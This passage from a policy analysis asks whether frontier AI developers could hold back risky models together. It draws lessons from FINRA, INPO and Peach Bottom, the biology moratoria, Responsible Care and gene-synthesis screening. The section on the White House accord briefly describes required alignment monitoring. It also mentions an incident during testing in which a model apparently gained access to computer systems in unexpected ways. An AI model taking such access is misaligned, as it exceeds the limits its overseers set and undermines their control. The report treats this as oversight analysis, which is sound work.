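| Rules | Bind all members, subject to SEC review | Bind only companies that agree to them by contract |
| Inspection | Can demand records and testimony from members | Sees what its members have agreed to show |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans from the industry | Expulsion, or the loss of a deposit |
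| Supervision | The SEC reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties | Its own board, and the courts if members sue |

Compulsory membership makes the other powers effective. A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally cannot keep dealing with the public, but a developer that resigned from a private authority could release its model the next day. Expulsion can destroy a brokerage, so in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

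Government supervision also protects joint rules from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable for making its members cut their private wire connections to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing, a decision no government agency had the power to review. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed members to charge fixed commissions, which would otherwise have been plain price fixing, because the SEC supervised the rates. A statute that put an AI authority under similar supervision might protect a joint agreement to withhold a system, but developers cannot create that protection themselves.

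Members could replace some of FINRA's other powers by contract. Besides paying deposits, they might have to give six months' notice before leaving, so that nobody could escape a six-week hold by resigning. But courts might refuse to enforce either term.

The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms and can punish one without endangering its budget. If three developers each paid a third of an authority's costs, one resignation would remove a third of its income.

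Even FINRA does not decide whether a product is safe to sell. Its closest equivalent to approval before release is its review of public share offerings. Its members may not sell the shares until FINRA says it has no objection to the underwriters' terms. That review covers what the underwriters charge and does not assess whether the shares are a good investment. A body that blocked the release of dangerous models would therefore need a power that FINRA does not have over securities.

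FINRA also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, although it and its predecessor had examined his brokerage firm for years. The fraud was in his investment advice business, and FINRA's authority covered only brokerage. An AI authority that oversaw testing before public release could similarly miss models that developers use only internally.

### The White House accord and its dates

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* counts the accord among the administration's voluntary safeguards. The signatories include Meta, which the planned authority might leave out at first, and SpaceX, which does not belong to the Forum. Zuckerberg could sign the accord without giving up his objection to coordination, because each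 company promises only to control its own models.

The companies and members of the administration's AI task force met on 3 December and set dates, which the White House announced and CNA reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

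The accord now has a timetable, which the French announcement of the Paris call lacked. The controls must monitor alignment and keep models from gaining access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". This wording covers failures like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, so withholding a release would not have prevented it.

The auditors will have less power than the word "auditor" suggests. The companies have four weeks to hire them, probably before any authority exists to accredit them. Developers that have not yet admitted outside evaluators stand to gain the most from hiring auditors. But under the terms CNA reported, the White House set no penalty for missing a date and did not require auditors to publish their findings or share them with the other signers. A company therefore would not learn from a rival's audit whether the rival was withholding a system.

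Nvidia signed the accord, and most developers depend on its chips. It could in theory impose a stronger sanction by refusing to supply a company that broke the accord, but no reported term provides for this. If the other signers arranged such a refusal, the excluded company could sue them under antitrust law, as the gas burner manufacturer did.

The government has no general power to stop a deployment, although export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks in 2026. Several bipartisan bills would require tests before deployment and create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but Tam reported that none had become law by late November.

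Within each company, the accord could still affect a decision to deploy. A board can order its managers to withhold a system, and its committee is supposed to review the company's compliance with the accord. If the committee also receives the auditor's findings, people with the authority to stop a release will have independent evidence about its safety. But they will have no assurance that rival companies would also hold back.

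## The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the private body that people most often recommend as a model for AI. American electricity companies have used it to inspect one another's nuclear plants since 1979. INPO has no legal power over its members, like the Frontier Model Forum, but it does grade them, which the Forum does not. One of its reports helped end the careers of a utility's two top executives.

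### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

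The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, made the owners of similar reactors shut them down for changes and stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year. A careful utility could lose the use of its own plants, or public consent to build new ones, because of a careless utility elsewhere. Joseph Rees described this situation in the title of his 1994 study, *Hostages of Each Other*.

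Liability law also gave utilities a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, Reddy explains, every reactor owner must help pay for a major accident at any other reactor once the private insurance runs out. In 1979 each owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, too little to worry a large utility, so fear of the public and the regulator was probably a stronger motive for cooperating. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988.

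A panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and the utilities founded INPO in December 1979. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and these utilities pay its whole budget.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Its teams combine permanent staff with people on loan from other utilities, who watch crews at work and bring what they learn back to their own companies. The teams judge the plant against written objectives that go beyond legal requirements. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the industry helps develop the standards, but INPO decides. At the end of a visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person.

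INPO then gives each plant a numerical grade, with 1 the best. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of the other utilities, who all attend its annual conference. A chief executive with a bad plant therefore has to face the people whose business it endangers. Admiral James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists this pressure among the ways it holds members accountable, along with blunt language, follow-up visits and insurance rates.

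Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer that the utilities own. It covers damage to plants and the cost of buying power while a plant is out of service, so a badly run plant costs every other member money. In the 1980s NEIL made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of insurance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that INPO's standards still help insurers decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

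INPO accredits the utilities' training programmes, and the NRC relies on that accreditation. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to every plant. Sharing lessons this way might have prevented the 1979 accident. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of INPO's power came at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Much of the story comes from a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988). By then both INPO and the NRC had been complaining for years.

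| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the two top executives | |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Gave the plant the lowest grade, 5, and called its standards "unacceptably low" | |
| June 1986 | | Fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors |
| October to November 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 | Chairman met the chief executive privately |
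| March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut |
| August to September 1987 | Warned the board committee, then returned the grade to 5 | Chairman rebuked the executives in public |
| January 1988 | Asked the company to send its criticism to the insurer, the co-owners and the NRC | |

INPO had identified the problem early. After the 1984 visit, its evaluators reported that managers would not confront or correct poor work, and that plant staff believed head office would overrule them if they tried. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the 1985 team listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of them about people's performance. Yet the plant ran for almost 15 months after it received the lowest grade.

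In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional. They saw operators asleep on duty, told the company's management without result, and then went to the NRC. The NRC received the tip on 24 March 1987 and a week later ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, according to an NRC notice. The company's internal interviews contained worse allegations, including that everybody in the control room had once been asleep, and there were also allegations of video games and rubber-band fights.

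In early December 1987 the company refused INPO's request to read the interviews. Pate telephoned and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and the company let one INPO manager read the files at its headquarters.

Pate's letter to the board committee blamed head office. He wrote that the company had held operators and plant managers to account but apparently nobody in the corporate organisation, and that the same managers in new positions were unlikely to change much. He supplied copies for every director and asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the other utilities that owned shares of the plant, and the NRC's chairman. After that, the executives could no longer control who knew what INPO thought of them. Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, left their posts in 1988.

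The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. The commission let the plant restart in 1989. INPO's pressure on the board therefore came while the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart. Before the shutdown, INPO had tried low grades, private meetings and early inspections with the same executives, but they stayed in place and the reactors kept running. INPO had diagnosed the problem better than the NRC but lacked the NRC's power to close the plant.

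### The record since 1980

American reactors have become much more reliable. The average reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. The industry produced 56 per cent of its maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation was often more profitable too.

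The risk of a serious accident is harder to measure because such accidents are so rare, but it has almost certainly fallen. By 1979 American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, with one serious accident, at Three Mile Island. They have run for more than 4,500 since then without another meltdown, when one would expect nine at the earlier rate. A single accident is a poor basis for a rate, but even if the true rate had been one in 1,500 reactor-years, the chance of none in 4,500 would be only about 5 per cent.

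It is less clear how much of this improvement INPO caused. Rees, drawing on well over one hundred interviews, credits it with a central part. Camacho cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work. But every US utility joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison. In the same years the NRC imposed hundreds of new requirements, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. From the late 1990s, competitive electricity markets gave many owners more reason to keep their reactors running. Output had risen only to 58 per cent of the maximum by 1985, when INPO was five years old, so either its methods took time to work or other causes mattered more.

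The new system's most serious failure also happened at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone unheard in the 1970s. In March 2002 workers found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. A stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure. Former NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky called it the country's "closest brush with disaster" since Three Mile Island. The damage had grown for years while INPO evaluated the plant and the NRC inspected it. A few months before the discovery, the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection for cracks. INPO responded by adding principles on safety culture to its standards in 2004.

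INPO and the NRC can miss the same fault, which weakens the case for treating one as a check on the other. Nieh has defended plans to cut back the NRC's inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is strong. That argument looks risky after Peach Bottom, where INPO's influence depended on a regulator willing to intervene.

Critics also object that people who live near a plant cannot see its INPO grade. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, sued the NRC to obtain safety reports that INPO had given the agency on condition of secrecy. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC because the industry had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material. INPO argues that utilities would disclose less if outsiders could read the reports. That is plausible, since the Philadelphia executives resisted bad news even in private. But the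 letter about Peach Bottom worked because it brought the problems to more people's attention, which suggests that secrecy also protects managers who ignore what INPO tells them.

### The attempt to copy INPO after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama's commission on the disaster looked to the nuclear industry for a remedy. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, wanted a body like INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). Pate and Ellis testified before the commission.

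World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarises three similarities the commission found between the industries. The reputation of each depends on its worst performer, neither can operate without the government's permission, and no government agency can match the companies' technical knowledge. The commission also had evidence that the drillers' safety depended on where they worked. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, shows that offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters between 2004 and 2009, though many of the same companies operated in both.

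The oil industry already had a private standard-setter, the American Petroleum Institute (API), but API was also the industry's chief lobbyist. The commission concluded that lobbying had compromised API's work on standards. Industry officials told it that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could reach. The government had then written many of those standards into its rules. For years API had also opposed a requirement that companies run a full safety management system. The commission therefore wanted a new body to develop, adopt and enforce standards.

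The oil industry created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but as part of the American Petroleum Institute. The center shares lessons from accidents and accredits the auditors who check companies' safety management systems. It has nothing like INPO's graded peer evaluations, whose results every chief executive hears. The audits are compulsory because the government made safety management systems mandatory after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Oil companies also had a reason for caution that utilities lacked. As the Oil & Gas Journal pointed out, operators and their contractors would worry about exposing proprietary information.

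The oil industry built something weaker, even though it had suffered a visible disaster, had a regulator and could follow the nuclear example. Ellis seems to have doubted that INPO could be copied. He gave a talk at Stanford University subtitled "Why Does It Work and Why Can't It Be Replicated?", according to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. The Frontier Model Forum avoids API's main conflict because it does not lobby, but it also answers to its own members.

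### Proposals for an INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed an equivalent for AI in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He distinguishes learning about new risks, which INPO does, from punishing companies that break rules, which it leaves to the government. Victor considers Amodei's embedded evaluators similar to INPO's but too dependent on the companies. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, likewise calls AI companies hostages of one another and urges them to regulate themselves before an incident does large-scale harm. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation for groups such as the Forum.

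The conditions that helped INPO hold to very different degrees for AI developers.

**Competition.** In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies, so a company that lent its best engineers to inspect another plant lost no customers. When Peach Bottom closed, Philadelphia Electric bought power elsewhere and kept supplying the same households. An AI developer that withholds a model can lose users to a rival within weeks. Victor concedes that few AI companies will lend out key employees or risk their intellectual property. He would have the new body hire its own reviewers from among the many engineers worried about alignment and pay them enough to stay. That solves the staffing problem, but the reviewers would still need to see company secrets, and they would lack the current, practical knowledge of peers working in the industry.

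No US agency can close an AI developer's system as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. Victor says the government seems to have lost any credible threat to intervene, which he calls perhaps AI's biggest problem, and he thinks the companies will have to build the oversight themselves. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less hopeful, arguing in its discussion of the White House accord that voluntary rules need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them. Peach Bottom and the oil industry's experience support this view.

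Frontier developers have no common insurer like the nuclear industry's NEIL and no duty to pay for one another's accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to borrow from nuclear liability law, and companies could set up a mutual insurer by contract. But if five developers shared every claim equally, the one that caused an accident would pay only a fifth of the bill, so it would have less reason to be careful. Premiums would have to depend on safety grades, so the pool would first need an inspector that all five trusted.

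Nuclear power is a more mature technology than AI. Reactors change slowly, and an experienced operator can recognise a badly run control room. AI developers replace their best models every few months, so a two-year inspection cycle would miss whole generations. Experts also disagree about what counts as adequate protection against misalignment. Victor replies that risk analysis will have to be fluid and may have to treat open and closed models differently. INPO started before there was an agreed definition of good operation, and it worked out much of its standard by comparing plants. An AI body could compare developers in the same way on security and incident response, where good practice is easier to define.

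Commercial reactors in the United States need a licence, so INPO always knew which companies it had to recruit. Victor thinks AI's concentration is an advantage, since a few companies control most of the frontier, and he would start with the large American developers and expand later. That would initially leave out Chinese and open-weight developers. Even INPO struggles to recruit newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. A former NRC official told him that start-ups question any expense that does not contribute directly to profit. Oklo, which Altman has supported, was one of the eight that had not joined, but it said it hoped to do so within the year.

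The Three Mile Island accident frightened the country within days. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far is serious enough to produce a strong system of self-regulation, but he warns that waiting will make such a system harder to build because more companies will have reached the frontier.

None of these differences prevents developers from copying INPO's inspections or its exchange of operating lessons, and most of the proposals ask for little more than that. Withholding a system is harder. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric severely but never closed a reactor. Its influence came from getting its findings past the managers to people with power over them. An AI evaluator with the right to write to a developer's full board, its insurers and its largest shareholders would have similar influence. At Anthropic those shareholders would include Google, which, unlike the utilities that shared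 Peach Bottom, sells a competing product.

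## Other industries and sciences that restrained themselves

Other fields are a better guide than INPO to whether rivals would stop risky work together. Biologists have done so twice, announcing each pause publicly. Companies have promised less. American chemical manufacturers promised to run cleaner and safer plants after a disaster in India, and the leading makers of synthetic DNA promised to refuse dangerous orders.

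### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA) and copy the result inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Scientists at a 1973 conference worried that bacteria carrying new genes might spread, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger.

The Academy's committee, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, replied with a public letter. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

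- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The hold was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to prepare guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

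Nobody inspected laboratories to check that they were observing the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months after the call for a moratorium, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the general moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The NIH issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976.

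The voluntary 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments gave scientists time to agree on precautions before the work spread. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH later relaxed its rules, so the danger was probably smaller than the scientists who called for the moratorium thought. If the moratorium was a mistake, it delayed their research only briefly.

### The bird flu moratorium, 2012–13

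H5N1 bird flu often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. In December the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

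On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers, 39 people in all according to The Independent, announced a 60-day pause. They would stop work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets (Nature's *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). Michael Osterholm, who sat on the US government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the decision but doubted that anyone could write an international plan in 60 days (CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*).

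The researchers extended the pause while governments reviewed laboratory safety. Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced form of the second-highest level of containment, but Canada's public health agency required the highest. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that anyone with approval from their government and institution should resume the work.

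The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, after about a year. They wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the benefits of the work outweighed its risks. Laboratories in the United States, or with American funding, were still expected to wait for the US government's rules, which came in February. Because no single body decided when the pause should end, it ended at different times in different countries.

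The pause gave governments a year to review the research, but both journals had published the original studies in full by mid-2012. The dispute continued, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding similar experiments for three years.

### Why the scientists kept to the holds

Neither moratorium carried a penalty, and why people complied is partly a matter of inference. One reason is that few laboratories could do the work, and the leading ones had called for the pause. The signers in 1974 included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. In 2012 the two teams that had altered the viruses were the first to stop.

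Scientists also had little to gain from cheating in secret, because they earn credit by publishing, and publishing would reveal the experiment. An AI developer, however, can secretly use a withheld system for its own research and profit from it.

Little money was at stake. Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium. In the payoff model, making the prize and the cost of waiting a fifth as large (V = 20 and c = 2) turns the earlier prisoner's dilemma (H = 400, with a shared flaw) into an assurance game. A laboratory then earns 8 if both hold and loses 20 if it goes ahead alone, so each needs only 26 per cent confidence that the other will hold.

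Compliance became harder once the potential rewards grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing others to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it. This broke the NIH's guidelines, not the moratorium, but the guidelines had the funder's authority behind them, which the moratorium lacked.

Funders and governments gave scientists a further reason to be careful. The NIH paid for much of the American work in 1974 and for both bird flu projects, so a laboratory that ignored a hold risked losing its funding as well as its colleagues' approval. Scientists could also expect lawmakers to act if they did not. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. These pressures were weaker than a licensing requirement, but they affected nearly everyone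 able to do the experiments.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

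The six codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to planning for emergencies. The codes called on companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Chemical Manufacturers Association did not send outsiders to check. It had expelled no company for poor performance when Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the first large test of the programme. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

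King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. The number of these firms in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

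Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they improved more slowly afterwards. When King and Lenox compared firms, the yearly rate at which companies cut their emissions rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. The gap was smaller when they compared individual facilities, where the rate rose by 13 points among non-members and 6 among members.

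Their evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, members' slower progress relative to their industry was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have looked worse because they reported emissions more carefully. They found no sign that the programme helped members cut pollution faster, and this conclusion is firmer. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could truthfully have advertised progress that its programme had not caused.

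Companies chose whether to join, so members and non-members are hard to compare. If the companies with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, members would improve slowly even under a useful programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by using factors that affect a firm's decision to join but not pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not directly clean up its plant in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this.

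The final version, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant cut its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals about four years of reductions at that rate.

The same two economists found a different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The results may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If so,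 a code without sanctions works best where companies already have reason to follow it.

### Whether certification changed the programme

Defenders of Responsible Care reply that these studies describe a programme that no longer exists. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent auditor and renew the certification every three years. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King takes some credit for the improvement, citing a federal report on the influence of his research with Lenox.

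The change addressed a weakness in the programme. The association had introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when campaigners telephoned plants two years later, only a quarter were willing and able to give them information that members were required to share.

Certification does not seem to have improved results, however. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no such effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities, and suggested that members had already made the safety improvements that were in their own interest.

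The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) counts more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and reports a 24 per cent fall in the most serious process accidents since 2017. These figures do not compare members with other companies, so they cannot show what the programme contributed.

Auditors certify a company's management practices, and a company can have good procedures without cutting its emissions. The Frontier Model Forum's safety requirement for applicants has the same weakness.

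### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly help somebody build a dangerous virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter showed the danger by ordering a fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London address. Three years later five competing suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Together they held 80 per cent of the market, according to *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009).

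Gene synthesis companies that join the scheme agree to check the customer and the full sequence of every gene order, comparing the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens. They may not make a sequence whose closest match is the smallpox virus. The founders consulted the FBI and other agencies for more than three years before announcing the scheme (ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*).

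The pact has lasted since 2009, which shows that commercial rivals can agree to refuse certain sales and stay in the agreement. But the suppliers give up very little, because almost all orders are harmless and none of them depends on selling smallpox genes. An AI developer that withholds its best model, by contrast, gives up a main source of future revenue.

The larger cost is the screening itself, which requires software and experts to examine doubtful matches. Few cost figures are public. A hypothetical $10 check would add 1 per cent to the price of a $1,000 order and 10 per cent to the price of a $100 order. As DNA gets cheaper, suppliers that skip screening gain a larger price advantage.

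The consortium requires a supplier to show that it can screen when it joins but does not require a later test, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). It had 23 members by 2022. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that members account for most of the world's capacity and that screening is still voluntary.

The consortium's market share overstates the protection it provides. If members make 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, a careless customer will probably be screened, but a determined one can look for a supplier in the other 20 per cent. Membership does not guarantee good screening either. In a test MIT researchers disclosed in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Nobody knows how many attacks the consortium has prevented, since refused customers seldom reveal their purpose.

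### Features that went with success and failure

If success means that the people who promised restraint practised it, these features went with success:

- The leaders in the work called for the hold and stopped their own work (both moratoria).
- The hold named particular experiments or products and left everything else alone (both moratoria and DNA screening).
- Breaking the promise brought little profit (both moratoria and DNA screening).
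- A funder or regulator stood behind the promise (both moratoria and, more strongly, INPO).

Other features went with failure or weak results:

- Members set their own targets and graded themselves (Responsible Care before certification).
- The association had no credible penalty (Responsible Care).
- The harm fell mainly on outsiders (chemical emissions).
- Suppliers outside the agreement could sell the same product (DNA screening).

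Six cases, counting INPO and the European carmakers, are too few to show which of these features matter. The two moratoria are so similar that they almost count as one case. Both were among publicly funded academic biologists and lasted a year or less, so it is unclear whether they held because few laboratories were involved or because little money was at stake. The carmakers also kept their agreement for years without outside checks, but each saved money by doing so.

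The list also leaves out most proposed holds that never began. In 1939 physicists tried to stop the publication of nuclear fission research, an episode that Time's *Doomsday* compares with Berg's appeal. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed for a time. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none announced a pause. None of the six cases involved competing companies jointly holding back a finished product they expected to be highly profitable.
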